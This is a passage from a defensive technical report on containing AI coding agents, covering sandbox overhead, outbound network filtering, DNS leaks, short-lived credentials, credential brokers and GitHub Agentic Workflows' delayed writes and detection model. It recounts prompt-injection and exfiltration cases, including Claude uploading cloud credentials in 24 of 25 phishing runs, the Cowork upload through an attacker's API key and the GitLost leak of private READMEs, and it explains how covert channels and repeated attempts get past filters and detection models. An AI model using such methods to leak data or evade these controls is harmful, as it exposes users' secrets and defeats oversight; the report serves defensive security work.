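| Isolation | Kernel | Start-up | Slowdown while running |
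|---|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | Host's | 6 ms | None measurable on a database test |
| bubblewrap | Host's | 30 ms | No figure |
| Docker | Host's | 260 ms | 24% lower throughput on the same test |
| gVisor | Its own, in software | 200 ms | None for pure computation, 2× for simple system calls, 10–200× at worst for heavy opening and closing of files |
| Firecracker | Its own | 100 ms | No figure |

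Start-up time matters if each command gets a new sandbox. A run with 300 commands would spend about 80 seconds starting Docker containers, or 9 seconds starting bubblewrap. If one container lasts for the whole run, the delay occurs only once and is too short to matter. The Redis database test involves many small network requests, so the 24% may not apply to compiling or testing code. gVisor's worst case is more worrying for coding agents, because installing packages and building a project can mean opening thousands of small files.

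Anthropic rates the overhead of virtual machines as high, while NVIDIA calls it frequently modest compared with the time spent on model calls. Both can be right, because Anthropic is comparing virtual machines with lighter kinds of isolation. When each model response takes several seconds, an extra tenth of a second at startup matters little to a developer.

Large images can cause much longer delays. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran 144 coding tasks in containers whose images averaged 3.5 GB. Starting the container and the agent took 31–48% of the total time, not counting the download. Tasks averaged about 6 minutes with one model and 11 with the other, so the delay lasted minutes. Most of it came from the container software, Podman, remapping the ownership of files throughout the image. A smaller image would shorten this step. Keeping a container open between tasks would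 avoid repeating it, but the container would then collect the leftovers that NVIDIA warns about.

Common tools often run without changes. Wang and Zheng ran Python, Node.js, the build tool make and the test tool pytest in Sandlock after giving them access to their temporary folders. They didn't test the many less common tools real projects use. Prasakis compared five virtual-machine sandboxes for Macs, including his own, and found minor inconveniences. In three of them, developers had to specify before starting which network ports they would need. None passed a test of whether programs inside the sandbox are notified when a file changes on the host, so a test runner might not notice that the developer has saved an edit.

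NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that an agent's process sandbox may need kernel features that aren't available inside a container, and may then silently fall back to weaker protection. An operator who relies on both the container and the sandbox should check from inside them that the agent can't read a forbidden file.

According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, many coding agents are built to run with full access to the machine and break in a simple container. GitHub's Agentic Workflows run agents as automated jobs on a virtual machine, the runner, which already has compilers and other tools. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that reinstalling these inside the agent's container would duplicate setup work and require the firewall to allow more download sites. Instead, GitHub mounts the runner's entire file system read-only inside the container, covers selected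 folders with empty ones, and makes the result the agent's root folder. The agent can run each compiler from its usual location but can't alter it, and it can't see the original contents of the covered folders.

For the bug-fix task, this would let the agent build the project without downloading a compiler, although it might still need the network for packages. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a looser version, in which only some system folders are read-only and the agent can read and write the runner's home directory. On a developer's laptop, the same setup would expose the cloud key. A runner's home directory is less sensitive because no developer keeps personal files there, but the agent could read any credential that an earlier step of the job had saved in it.

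These inconveniences explain only part of why many developers use no sandbox at all. Of the 68 coding-agent users in Prasakis's survey, 38% were using one and 51% never had. He recruited them through his own professional and university contacts, and a third of them worked in security, so sandbox use among ordinary developers may well be lower. Of the 35 who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered it, while nine thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. Making sandboxes easier to use might persuade the nine, but the 21 would probably benefit more from tools that turn a sandbox on by default, as the code editor Zed does for its agent's terminal.

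### Settings that took effect too early

A sandbox can't contain code that runs before the sandbox starts. For example, commands in a repository's settings could once run before Claude Code asked whether the developer trusted the folder. Three of the reports to Anthropic described flaws of this kind. In the simplest case, a developer only had to start Claude Code in a repository they had downloaded to review someone's proposed change. In the other two, Claude Code also processed something from the folder before asking.

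Anthropic advises developers of similar tools to be as wary of opening a project as of a request from the internet. Its own fix restores the user's choice by making Claude Code wait for their agreement, but it can't ensure that users choose carefully. People who approve 93% of other prompts may well approve this one too.

Files that an agent writes inside a sandbox can also cause harm outside it, because trusted programs there may act on them (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, July 2026). NVIDIA's red team recommends that agents never be able to change their own configuration files, even inside the project folder and with the user's approval. Zed blocks its agent from writing to a project's `.git` folder, which can contain scripts that run outside the sandbox. Neither rule can cover ordinary source code, which the agent has to write and somebody will eventually run.

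## Limiting outbound network access

A container that holds only the repository keeps the cloud key away from the agent, but if the network is open, the agent can still send the source code and the GitHub token anywhere. Egress filtering blocks many of these transfers by applying rules to outbound requests, usually in a proxy. The usual policy is default-deny, which means the proxy refuses every destination that isn't on an allowlist.

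### The path of one request

In one of the stricter setups that Anthropic documents, the agent's container has no network. If the agent runs a command that downloads a Python package, a direct connection fails, and so does the lookup that turns a hostname such as `pypi.org` into a numeric address. The container can reach the outside only through a socket, a special file that lets two programs on the same machine exchange data. The operator mounts the socket into the container and runs a proxy at the other end, on the host.

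The operator also sets an environment variable that directs programs to the proxy. When the download program requests a connection to `pypi.org`, the proxy opens it only if that name is on its allowlist. The program and the package server then set up encryption between themselves, so the proxy can't read the data it passes along, but it can still log which host the program contacted. A virtual machine can use the same design, with a virtual socket to the host instead of a file.

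Some programs ignore the proxy environment variable. According to Anthropic, curl, pip, npm and git use it, but the `fetch` function in Node.js doesn't by default. In a container with no network, a program that ignores the variable can't connect to anything, which is safe but inconvenient. Alternatively, the operator can give the container a network and redirect its traffic to the proxy, whether or not the program uses the variable.

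### Addresses, hostnames and full requests

The simplest filter checks the numeric address and port of each connection. It works for any protocol, including SSH and database connections, but it can't distinguish between the many unrelated websites that share an address. Addresses also change, so OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* advises operators who build a firewall from a list of domains to keep its addresses up to date.

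A hostname filter reads the hostname that a program gives the proxy when requesting a connection, or the one in the unencrypted opening message of a secure connection. It can allow `pypi.org` and refuse another site at the same IP address. The path, headers and contents stay encrypted, so the filter can't distinguish the company's repository on `github.com` from an attacker's. It also relies on the program to supply the true hostname. Anthropic warns that code in Claude Code's sandbox may be able to reach forbidden hosts through domain fronting, in which the visible hostname differs from the one the receiving server acts on.

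The proxy has to decrypt a request to inspect all of it, then encrypt it again before sending it on. The operator installs a certificate in the sandbox so that programs accept the proxy in place of the real server. Rules can then depend on the path or the requested action. For example, the firewall for GitHub's Copilot agent accepts rules for whole domains and for URLs. According to GitHub, a URL rule can allow one project's folder on a package server while the neighboring project stays blocked.

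Decrypting traffic at the proxy has drawbacks. Programs that accept only a particular certificate stop working, and the proxy becomes a target because it handles every password and file in readable form. The proxy can also miss a secret, because an agent can encode a key so that it no longer looks like one.

### Name lookups

A DNS lookup can leak data even when the firewall blocks every connection. The resolver, the server that handles lookups, forwards queries for names it has not cached to the domain's own name server. An attacker who runs that name server receives the name, including any data the agent put in it.

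NVIDIA recommends limiting DNS lookups to designated trusted resolvers. GitHub's Agent Workflow Firewall does this, using Google's resolvers by default, and GitHub says that it prevents leaks to name servers controlled by an attacker. The firewall blocks direct queries to those servers, but a public resolver accepts queries for any domain, so it would presumably forward one for the attacker's domain. To prevent these leaks, an operator needs a resolver that answers only for permitted names, or a sandbox in which programs can't do lookups at all. Programs in Claude Code's sandbox can't do lookups, and its proxy looks up a name only after the name has passed the allowlist.

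Lookups can also send an agent somewhere it shouldn't go, since a permitted hostname might resolve to an address inside the company's network or to the address where a cloud server's credentials are available. Codex's proxy blocks names that resolve to non-public addresses, but OpenAI cautions that this only reduces the risk. The answer to a lookup can change between the check and the connection, a trick called DNS rebinding. Claude Code's proxy refuses names that resolve only to the machine itself or to link-local addresses, which include the one for cloud credentials. It allows permitted names on the company's private network, which a company needs if it runs its own package server.

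### Package mirrors and read-only requests

A package mirror is a server that holds a company's own copies of the packages it uses. Anyone can publish to a public registry such as npm, so an agent that can reach one can install a stranger's code, and could perhaps upload data with a stranger's credentials. An operator who puts a mirror on the allowlist can leave the public registries off. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) gives an internal package registry as an example of an entry that administrators can add for all of an organization's repositories at once. The mirror should refuse uploads from the agent, and someone has to keep it supplied with the packages the agent needs.

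Another solution is to install the packages before the agent starts. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex has a setup phase with full internet access, followed by an agent phase that is offline by default. Secrets that the operator configures for the environment are available only during setup. This design protects better against prompt injection than against malicious dependencies. The hostile bug report can't influence setup because the agent hasn't read it yet, but installing a hostile package often runs its code while the network is open and the secrets are present.

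Operators who need a connection during the agent phase can limit it to reading. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes an option that permits only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which are meant for retrieving information, and blocks methods such as POST that send or change it. This stops ordinary uploads. But the URL in a GET request can contain a key, so the limit helps only if the attacker can't see requests to the permitted hosts. The limit would also block the push and the reply in the bug-fix task, and even downloading a repository with git over HTTPS, which uses POST.

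A proxy can restrict requests by HTTP method only if it can read the method. Vaughan (2026) notes in *Codex CLI Network Proxy* that the local version of Codex turns off SOCKS5, a general-purpose proxy protocol, in its read-only mode. The proxy can't tell whether a request inside an encrypted SOCKS5 tunnel is read-only.

### GitHub's Agent Workflow Firewall

GitHub built the Agent Workflow Firewall for agents that run as automated jobs on its servers. It combines hostname filtering with forced redirection, so neither the agent nor its tools need any changes. A request to `api.github.com` goes through these steps:

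1. Before the agent starts, the firewall creates a private network with two containers, one for the agent and one for Squid, an established proxy program. It sets redirect rules in the agent's container and then drops the privilege needed to change them.
2. The agent opens a connection to `api.github.com`. The redirect rules send it to Squid, even if the program ignores its proxy settings.
3. Squid reads the hostname without decrypting anything. It checks a blocklist first and then the allowlist, and returns an error if the name is blocked or missing from the allowlist.
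4. If the host is permitted, Squid connects to it and relays the encrypted data in both directions.
5. Rules on the host machine check everything that leaves the private network. They let Squid connect to the outside. Any other container can reach only Squid and the chosen name servers, and the host drops the rest.

The host's rules also apply to any other containers the agent starts, and they still block outbound connections when another part fails. If Squid crashes, connections time out. If the redirect rules never took effect, the host blocks the agent's direct connections. An attacker with administrator rights on the host could delete the rules, but GitHub accepts that risk because such an attacker would already control the machine.

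Data sent to a permitted destination passes the redirect rules, the proxy and the host's rules. GitHub says that an attacker must defeat all three to get data out, but this is true only for forbidden destinations. GitHub's own setup example puts `api.github.com` on the allowlist and gives the agent a GitHub token.

In the bug-fix task, the firewall would stop the agent from sending the source code or the token to the attacker's server, but not from posting them to the attacker's repository on GitHub or quoting them in the reply to the bug report. It also wouldn't affect a planted file that a colleague later runs on another machine.

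The designers considered mitmproxy, a decrypting proxy that might have caught stolen data in the body of a request. They chose Squid because it needs no extra certificate and preserves end-to-end encryption. The firewall has an optional decrypting mode, which lets operators write rules for URL paths and allow only their own organization's paths. In this mode, the firewall creates a new certificate authority for each run, valid for a day at most and trusted only in the agent's container. Such rules could block access to the attacker's repository, but not to the public issue, because the issue belongs to the company.

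### What the vendors allow by default

Most users probably never change the network settings, so the defaults matter a lot. Defaults differ widely, even between two versions of the same product.

| Product | Network access for the agent's commands by default | What the default leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, local | None | The user can approve a command that needs the network |
| Codex, cloud | None once setup is finished | Setup has full internet access |
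| Copilot cloud agent | GitHub's own hosts and a recommended allowlist | The firewall doesn't cover MCP servers or setup steps |
| Claude Code, local | No filter, because the sandbox is off | Protection depends on permission settings |
| Claude Code, cloud | An allowlist of package registries and other development sites | GitHub and connector traffic take separate routes |

Codex has the strictest defaults, but a single setting can undo them. According to OpenAI, turning on network access for the local version gives commands unrestricted direct access unless the developer also turns on the proxy feature. The proxy allows no outside destinations until someone adds them.

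The recommended allowlist for Copilot's agent covers package sources for common operating systems and programming languages, container registries, certificate authorities and sites for downloading browsers. When the firewall blocks a request, it adds a warning to the pull request that lists the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it, so a reviewer may learn of an attempted leak. GitHub says that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall and that it isn't a comprehensive security solution.

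Claude Code's local sandbox starts with an empty allowlist, but the user has to turn the sandbox on. Anthropic says that if the sandbox can't start, for example because a required package is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. Claude may also ask to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, and the tool that fetches web pages isn't subject to the sandbox's allowlist. Administrators can require the sandbox, forbid the retries and refuse unlisted hosts outright, so a company can get much stronger protection than an individual who accepts the defaults.

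When a sandboxed command needs to connect to a new host, Claude Code normally asks the user, and a simple yes lasts for the rest of the session. NVIDIA argues that tools should never remember approvals, because one legitimate approval can permit a later attack. Claude Code's auto mode is closer to that advice, because a second model reviews the hosts each command needs and its approval expires when the command ends.

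The cloud version of Claude Code comes with a network filter, but its default allowlist is very broad. Anthropic's published list includes Google's cloud storage, Cloudflare's R2 storage and every address under `amazonaws.com`. Developers may need these because packages and container images are often stored there. But an attacker can rent storage from the same companies, and a filter that checks only hostnames can't identify whose storage the agent is using. A team that works with sensitive code would do better to replace the default list with only the hosts it needs.

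GitHub traffic from these cloud sessions goes through a separate proxy, which answers API requests only for the repositories attached to the session. In the bug-fix task, this would stop the agent from using the API to read the company's other private repositories or to post in the attacker's repository. The public repository would have to be attached for the agent to reply there, so the reply could still leak private information.

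Cursor's *Secrets & Network* says the company's cloud agents have internet access by default. Customers can restrict it by user, team or environment.

### The phishing exercise

Without limits on outbound network access, a prompt can lead an agent to send out credentials. In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, the emailed prompt listed several ordinary-looking setup steps, one of which was to read and upload the machine's cloud credentials. Claude sent them out in 24 of 25 repeats.

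Anthropic says a classifier had nothing anomalous to catch because the instructions came from the user, and that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. Some contractors might have objected, since sending credentials to an unfamiliar server is odd no matter who requests it. But a company can't count on every contractor, or evidently on the model, to object.

An egress filter would have blocked the upload whatever the user intended, and a file boundary around the credentials would have left Claude with nothing to send. If the filter had prompted the employee to allow the new host, they might well have agreed, because they already trusted the email. A strict allowlist that refuses without prompting wouldn't have depended on their judgment. Turning on Claude Code's sandbox would have provided only the network limit, because it lets commands read credential files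 unless someone blocks them.

After the exercise, Anthropic staff shared the working prompt on Slack to discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so Anthropic added a distinctive marker to the thread so it could tell if an agent picked up the prompt.

### A leak through a permitted address

A strict allowlist would have kept the phishing prompt from sending out credentials, because they went to an unlisted server. It didn't stop the attack on Anthropic's Cowork, because the data went to `api.anthropic.com`, which had to be on the list for Cowork to function.

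The malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key, a credential that identifies a customer's account. Claude used the key to upload the user's other files through the service's file-storage function. Cowork's proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, and the files ended up in the attacker's account.

Anthropic now treats each allowlist entry as a capability grant that permits everything a program can do at that address. It had previously treated the allowlist as a list of places Claude could safely contact, but allowing `api.anthropic.com` so that Claude could run also allowed uploads to any customer's account. Anyone writing an allowlist should therefore check whether each host accepts uploads and whether a stranger could have an account there. Both are true of GitHub, cloud storage and many logging services.

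Anthropic fixed the problem by adding a second proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine. This proxy intercepts and decrypts traffic to Anthropic's API. The virtual machine receives its own token when a session starts, and the proxy passes only requests that carry this token. It rejects any other key, including one an attacker has hidden in a file. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data on the agent's behalf. Claude can still upload files, but only to the user's own account, where the attacker can't read them.

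The check has to happen on the user's side because Anthropic's servers can't tell whether a request came from Cowork or another customer's program. To the server, the upload with the attacker's key looked like an ordinary customer storing files. However, an agent that took complete control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with a proxy inside it.

Other services need their own version of this fix because each identifies accounts differently. For example, the GitHub proxy for Claude Code's cloud sessions ties requests to particular repositories. Broad entries need checking too. A configuration that OpenAI published from its own use of Codex blocks the text-sharing site Pastebin and automatically allows every address under `openai.com`. Those addresses include an API that other customers also use, so the entry is safe only if something else ties requests to the company's account.

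### Keys are much smaller than code

An operator might also limit how much data the agent can send. This could protect the source code, but it can't protect a key.

If the operator capped uploads at 1 MB per run, an attacker would need about 100 runs to copy a 100 MB repository, or somewhat fewer with compression. The cap would not prevent the theft of a 40-character key. If each character is one of 64 possibilities, the key has 240 bits (6 per character) and would fit into a single run's allowance more than 33,000 times.

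A limit on outbound data tight enough to keep the key from leaking would also stop the agent from working. The reply to the bug report is longer than 40 characters, and so are many ordinary web addresses. A single name lookup can contain up to 253 characters. Even the agent's choice of what to download can leak information. If the attacker could observe which of 1,024 permitted files the agent requested, each request would reveal 10 bits, and 24 requests would reveal the key. GitHub explicitly excludes such covert channels from the attacks its workflows are meant to stop.

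Volume limits are also hard to apply to the model's own service. An agent sends the model the code it is working on, often many times in one run, so large uploads to that address are normal. The Cowork attack sent files out through the same address.

Source code and keys need different protection. Volume limits and alerts can make stealing a large codebase slow and noticeable, although an attacker who wants one valuable file may stay under the limit. A key has to stay out of the sandbox altogether, for example in a credential broker that adds it to approved requests.

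### What default-deny breaks

The most obvious problem with blocking network access is that the agent can't install packages. Installs fail in Claude Code's cloud environments if the operator chooses no network access, which is why the default permits the common registries. Codex's offline agent phase works well if the setup script has installed everything the task needs. If the agent discovers partway through that it needs another package, it has to do without or wait for a person to change the settings.

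Network limits also cause problems for programs that don't use web protocols. In Claude Code's local sandbox, most database drivers and plain SSH can't connect even to a permitted host. Docker doesn't work there. On a Mac, git over SSH fails, and GitHub's command-line tool `gh` may fail when it checks certificates.

Anthropic suggests running such tools outside the sandbox, where they have the user's full access and no network filter. In the bug-fix task, a developer on a Mac might exempt `gh` so that the agent can post its reply. `gh`, which holds the GitHub token, would then run without a network filter. In the cloud version, `gh issue` and `gh pr` fail for a different reason. They use GitHub's GraphQL interface, which the GitHub proxy rejects, so the agent must reply through another interface.

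Documentation is harder to allowlist than packages because it is spread over many sites. OpenAI says that finding the right domains may take some trial and error. GitHub's Agentic Workflows also apply the allowlist to links in the text that the agent reads, replacing links to unlisted sites with "(redacted)". This removes some links planted by attackers, but it would also remove useful links from honest bug reports, which might point to a crash log or a small program that reproduces the fault.

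An agent can still have a limited form of web search. By default, Codex searches an index that OpenAI maintains and returns stored results instead of fetching live pages. This makes hostile text less likely to reach the agent, though OpenAI still advises treating the results as untrusted. Because the search doesn't request live pages, the agent also can't use it to leak data to an attacker's server. However, the index may not include very recent pages.

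Tighter policies take more work to set up. NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference* describes OpenShell, a sandbox whose rules specify which programs may contact which hosts. OpenShell's default policy works with Claude Code, but it only partly covers OpenCode and doesn't cover Codex. Without a custom policy, the proxy blocks even Codex's calls to the model.

Measurements of how much network restrictions interfere with agents' work are hard to find. Vendors' documentation lists what fails but doesn't report task success rates with the network open, filtered and off. A useful test would run the same tasks under all three settings, on projects whose packages aren't already installed. Without such a test, a team can roughly estimate the effect by counting the blocked requests in its proxy logs that came from legitimate work.

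## Short-lived credentials and delayed write access

Network filters can't fully protect the GitHub token in the bug-fix task, because the agent has to reach GitHub to push the branch and post the reply, and GitHub requires a credential for both. The company can still decide what that credential permits, how long it works and whether the agent ever holds it. It can also delay the agent's writes until the run is over, so software or a person can check them before they reach anyone else.

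### Four properties of a credential

A credential is data, such as a password, key or token, that a service accepts as proof of permission. Its scope is the set of resources and actions it permits, for example reading code in one repository or changing settings in all of them. Its lifetime is the time from issue to expiry, although an owner who notices a theft can revoke it sooner.

A credential works only at a service that accepts it. A cloud provider, for example, won't accept a GitHub token. Some tokens also name their intended recipient in a field called the audience, and a server not named there should reject the token. If an agent sends such a token to the wrong server, whoever runs that server can use it only at the intended recipient, provided other servers check the audience.

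A credential is in the custody of every person and program that can read it. If a token is stored in an environment variable, every program that inherits the variable can read the token, including test scripts and any code that runs when the agent installs a package.

Both secrets in the example have a far wider scope than the task needs, and every program the developer runs can read the cloud key. Such keys often have no expiry date.

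The name of a permission can also be misleading. In *Fine-grained PAT with "read-only" Issues permissions can still create issues*, a GitHub user describes creating an issue in a public repository with a token that had only read permission for issues. (A PAT is a personal access token, which a person creates for their own account.) The user concedes that public repositories let outsiders open issues anyway. But an attacker can own a public repository, so a manipulated agent could use a supposedly read-only token to post private data there.

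### Issuing short-lived tokens

People usually create long-lived tokens by hand and paste them into a settings page. A program can instead request a fresh token whenever it needs one. GitHub Apps work this way. A GitHub App is an identity for a program, which an organization installs on some or all of its repositories. Issuing an installation token takes three steps:

1. The program signs a short statement of its identity with the App's private key and names the repositories and permissions it needs.
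2. GitHub checks the signature and returns a token limited to them.
3. The program sends the token with each request until it expires, an hour after issue.

Each permission applies to every repository the token covers. A single token for the bug-fix task would let the agent write code and issues in both repositories, so a manipulated agent could push private code straight to the public one. Two tokens avoid this, one for code in the private repository and one for issues in the public repository.

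The private key doesn't expire, and its holder can request tokens for every repository where the organization has installed the App. Short-lived tokens therefore provide little protection if the agent can read the key used to request them.

Workload identity removes the need for a stored key because the platform that runs a job confirms the job's identity. GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for automated jobs, can issue each job a signed statement identifying its repository and workflow, in a format called OpenID Connect (OIDC). A company tells its cloud provider in advance which repositories and workflows to trust. When a job presents its statement, the provider checks the signature and returns temporary credentials. The job then doesn't need a permanent cloud key to deploy the company's product, though developers who work on the servers by hand still need a way to log in.

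GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification* applies the same idea to an agent's tools. The gateway is a program between the agent and its MCP servers. It fetches a short-lived OIDC token for each server that needs one, with that server's address as the default audience, and adds the token to outgoing requests. It renews tokens 60 seconds before they expire. The gateway doesn't verify the tokens' signatures, so each server must verify them itself. A server that skipped the audience check would also accept tokens meant for other servers.

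The gateway can fetch these tokens because GitHub Actions gives the job a second credential for requesting them. The agent must not have that credential, or it could request new tokens for as long as the job runs.

### A 90-day token and a one-hour token

Suppose one company gives its agent a token that lasts 90 days and covers 200 repositories, while another issues a one-hour token for a single repository at the start of each run. The table includes the two mixed cases to separate the effects of scope and lifetime.

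| Token | Repositories exposed within minutes of the theft | Repositories exposed a day later |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days, 200 repositories | 200 | 200 |
| One hour, 200 repositories | 200 | 0 |
| 90 days, one repository | 1 | 1 |
| One hour, one repository | 1 | 0 |

The second column assumes the 90-day token still has at least a day left. A thief who steals a token at a random point in its life has, on average, 45 days to use the long-lived token or 30 minutes to use the short-lived one.

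Expiry is most useful when a credential sits somewhere for a while before anyone finds it, for example in a log, a backup or a published file. If the secrets in Claude Code users' published approval files had been one-hour tokens, most would presumably have stopped working before a stranger found them.

An attacker using prompt injection has much less need to wait. The agent can send out a token within seconds of receiving it, and the attacker's program can use it at once. If copying a repository takes ten seconds, that program can copy all 200 in about 33 minutes, well within the hour. Expiry would only stop the attacker from coming back the next day for new code. A narrow scope limits the first theft as well as later ones, so a company with time for only one improvement should usually narrow the scope.

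In the bug-fix task, even the one-hour token for one repository exposes the product's source code to an attacker, because the agent has to read it. No choice of scope or lifetime can protect that code from a manipulated agent during the run.

A run can also outlast its short-lived token, and something then has to request a replacement. If the agent can do that itself, so can an attacker who controls the agent. It is safer for a program outside the sandbox to request the new token.

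### Credential brokers

A credential broker is a component outside the sandbox that holds a secret so that the agent never sees it. The agent sends a request without a credential, and the broker checks the request against its rules. If the request is approved, the broker adds the secret and forwards it. The gateway described above is a broker, and so is the API proxy in GitHub Agentic Workflows, which holds the language model key. The agent's container doesn't have the key and sends its model requests through the proxy.

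A broker prevents theft of the secret, so an attacker can't copy it to another machine or use it after the run ends. This removes the most harmful consequences of a leak. All requests that use the secret also pass through the broker, where the operator can log them, limit their number or refuse some.

A manipulated agent can still misuse the access by asking the broker to act. GitHub's documentation warns operators not to treat the API proxy as a "separate caller-authentication boundary" for code already running in the agent's container. The proxy can't distinguish the agent's requests from those of a hostile package the agent has just installed. Both can use the model at the company's expense, although they can't take the key.

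The consequences are worse when the secret is a GitHub token. Suppose the company moves its 200-repository token into a broker. An instruction in the hostile bug report leads the agent to request a file from an unrelated private repository, and the broker uses the token to fetch it. The token is safe, but the file is now in the agent's prompt and can go out in the reply. A broker therefore needs either narrow access rules or a narrow token. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, developers can list the repositories that the agent may read through the GitHub tools. According to GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations*, the default is "all", which means every repository that the token can reach.

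A broker also cannot control credentials that the attacker supplies, such as the API key in the attack on Cowork. Hiding the user's own credentials would not have prevented that leak.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows combines a broker with delayed writes. A developer describes a task, such as sorting new issues or investigating failed builds, in plain English in a Markdown file, and a compiler turns the file into an ordinary GitHub Actions job that runs a coding agent. GitHub made it generally available for every repository on github.com on October 28, 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*).

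An ordinary Actions job is a poor place for an untrusted agent. All its parts share one virtual machine, and tokens sit in environment variables and configuration files that any process there can read. GitHub therefore set out to give the agent no secrets at all. Separate containers hold the credentials that the run needs:

- The API proxy holds the key for the language model.
- The MCP gateway holds the credentials for the agent's other tools.
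- The connector for GitHub holds the token for reading issues and code.

GitHub calls this a fundamental trade-off between security and utility, and the model proxy is available only for agents that support it.

During the run, the agent can read from GitHub but can't change anything there. When it wants to post a comment or open a pull request, it calls a tool that records the request in a file. GitHub calls these requests safe outputs. After the agent stops, the requests go through several checks.

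The first checks use fixed rules. The workflow's author chooses which kinds of write the agent may request. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists a default cap for nearly all of them. Under these defaults, each run may create at most one comment, one new issue, one pull request and ten review comments on lines of code. Other rules remove known secrets and links to unapproved sites from the text.

A separate job then runs a detection model, which checks for leaked secrets, malicious code and actions outside the task. The model receives the recorded requests, the proposed code changes and the original instructions, and it has no write permission. Workflow authors can add conventional scanners, such as TruffleHog for credentials and Semgrep for dangerous code patterns. By default, a bad verdict stops the workflow before it writes anything.

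If the requests pass, another set of jobs carries them out, each with only the permission it needs. The job that adds a comment, for example, can write to issues but not to code. The agent has stopped running by then, so even an attacker who completely controlled it could have affected GitHub only through the recorded requests.

The detection step is the least dependable part. By default it uses the same AI engine as the agent, so wording that works on one may well work on the other. An attacker can also try more than once. If the detection model caught 90% of leaking comments and its errors were independent, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 65% chance of getting at least one through.

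Operators can also weaken the step by using warn mode, in which the workflow publishes a flagged request with a warning attached instead of blocking it. This happened in GitHub's own repository on July 12, 2026, when the detection engine failed to produce any result and the workflow opened its pull request anyway, with a note that somebody had to review it. Warn mode makes sense for a team that reads such notes.

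The guarantees also depend on the rest of the configuration. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out that the protections don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. The compiler's strict mode, which is on by default, rejects write permissions for the agent. An author who turns it off can let the agent write to GitHub directly, without any of the checks.

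Delayed writes may still happen without human review. Some safe outputs publish text or even merge a pull request automatically once the rules allow it. For high-risk writes, a company can require a person to decide before they happen. A reviewer looking at one finished set of changes would probably pay more attention than a developer answering dozens of permission prompts, though reviewing hundreds of runs a day could cause the same fatigue.

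Delayed writes make some work awkward. The agent gets an identifier for each request, which confirms only that the system has recorded the request. The agent can make one request depend on another, so that the reply in the bug-fix task goes out only if the pull request succeeded. But the system doesn't undo a completed write if a later one fails. The agent also can't open a pull request, wait for the company's build server to test it and correct the code in the same run, so it has to find faults with the tests in its own container. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* is still a working draft, so some of these details may change.

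### What the design leaves open in the example task

To do the bug-fix task this way, the company would start the workflow from the public issue and add a token for the private repository. The agent would then run on GitHub's servers, where it could still reach the source code but not the attacker's preferred targets, the cloud key and the GitHub token, unless an earlier step of the job had saved a credential to disk.

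| Outbound channel | Main obstacle | What an attacker could still use |
|---|---|---|
| Direct connection | GitHub's firewall refuses unlisted hosts | Name lookups, if the resolver forwards them |
| Permitted service | The agent holds no company token | A token that the attacker supplies |
| Authorized write | Caps, content checks and the detection model | Private text in the permitted reply |
| Code that runs later | The same checks, applied to the proposed changes | A harmful file that passes them |

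The reply that the agent is allowed to post is the largest gap in these protections. The caps prevent a manipulated agent from flooding a project with comments, but one message is enough to leak data. GitHub allows up to 65,000 characters in the body of a new issue, enough for about 1,600 lines of code at 40 characters each. The caps also apply separately to each run, so an attacker who files ten bug reports may get ten replies.

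Content checks work much better for keys than for code. Many keys have a recognizable format that a scanner can search for. Since 2025, GitHub has offered this scanning for agents that use its MCP server with public repositories, and it blocks credentials in the data that passes through their tool calls. But a function from a private file, or a paragraph about an unreleased product, looks like any other text. A rule against code would also block legitimate replies to bug reports, which may include a few lines of it.

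The company could close this channel by replacing the agent's reply with a fixed sentence, such as a notice that a fix is under review. The reporter would then receive no explanation or request for more detail, which may be acceptable if the codebase is private.

The delay helps more with code that runs later, because nothing reaches the private repository until the checks finish. A planted file could still pass them, and a build server might run it as soon as the pull request opens. In July 2026, GitHub began holding workflow runs that look malicious until a collaborator with write access reviews them, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026). GitHub also announced that it would block the `pull_request_target` event by default from December 2, 2026. This event can start a job with access to the repository's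 secrets when an outsider proposes a change. Both measures are for public repositories, so the company would need its own rule that jobs on an agent's unreviewed branch get no secrets.

### GitLost

The GitLost disclosure of July 2026 is a real case of private text leaking through a permitted comment. Levi and other researchers at Noma Security tested a workflow that ran when someone assigned an issue. The workflow read the issue's title and body and replied with a comment. It could also read the organization's other repositories, public and private.

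The researchers filed an issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive. One of GitHub's automations assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched the README files of a public and a private repository and posted both in a public comment. Levi found that the attack also worked with other triggers.

The agent leaked the text using its own credential and without exceeding its permissions. It read files that its token covered and requested one comment, which was within the default cap. A README normally contains no keys, so a secret scanner would have found nothing. A detection model might have recognized the text as private, but by design it receives only the recorded requests and their context, and can't look up where a passage came from.

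In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi attributes the leak to a mismatch between where an agent's permissions apply and where its inputs come from. The agent could read private repositories, took some of its instructions from a public one, and had a built-in way to publish. Invariant Labs had demonstrated the same combination in May 2025 with GitHub's MCP server.

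GitHub seems to bear at least part of the responsibility, though it is debatable whether this was a flaw in its product or a mistake in one workflow. GitHub says the agent can read only the current repository and public ones by default, so somebody had to add a token for the private repositories. But the list of readable repositories defaults to everything the token covers, and the product allowed a workflow author to combine read access to private repositories, a trigger open to strangers and a public reply. Few workflow authors would think through all three at once. GitHub knows which repositories are private, so it is well placed to refuse the combination.

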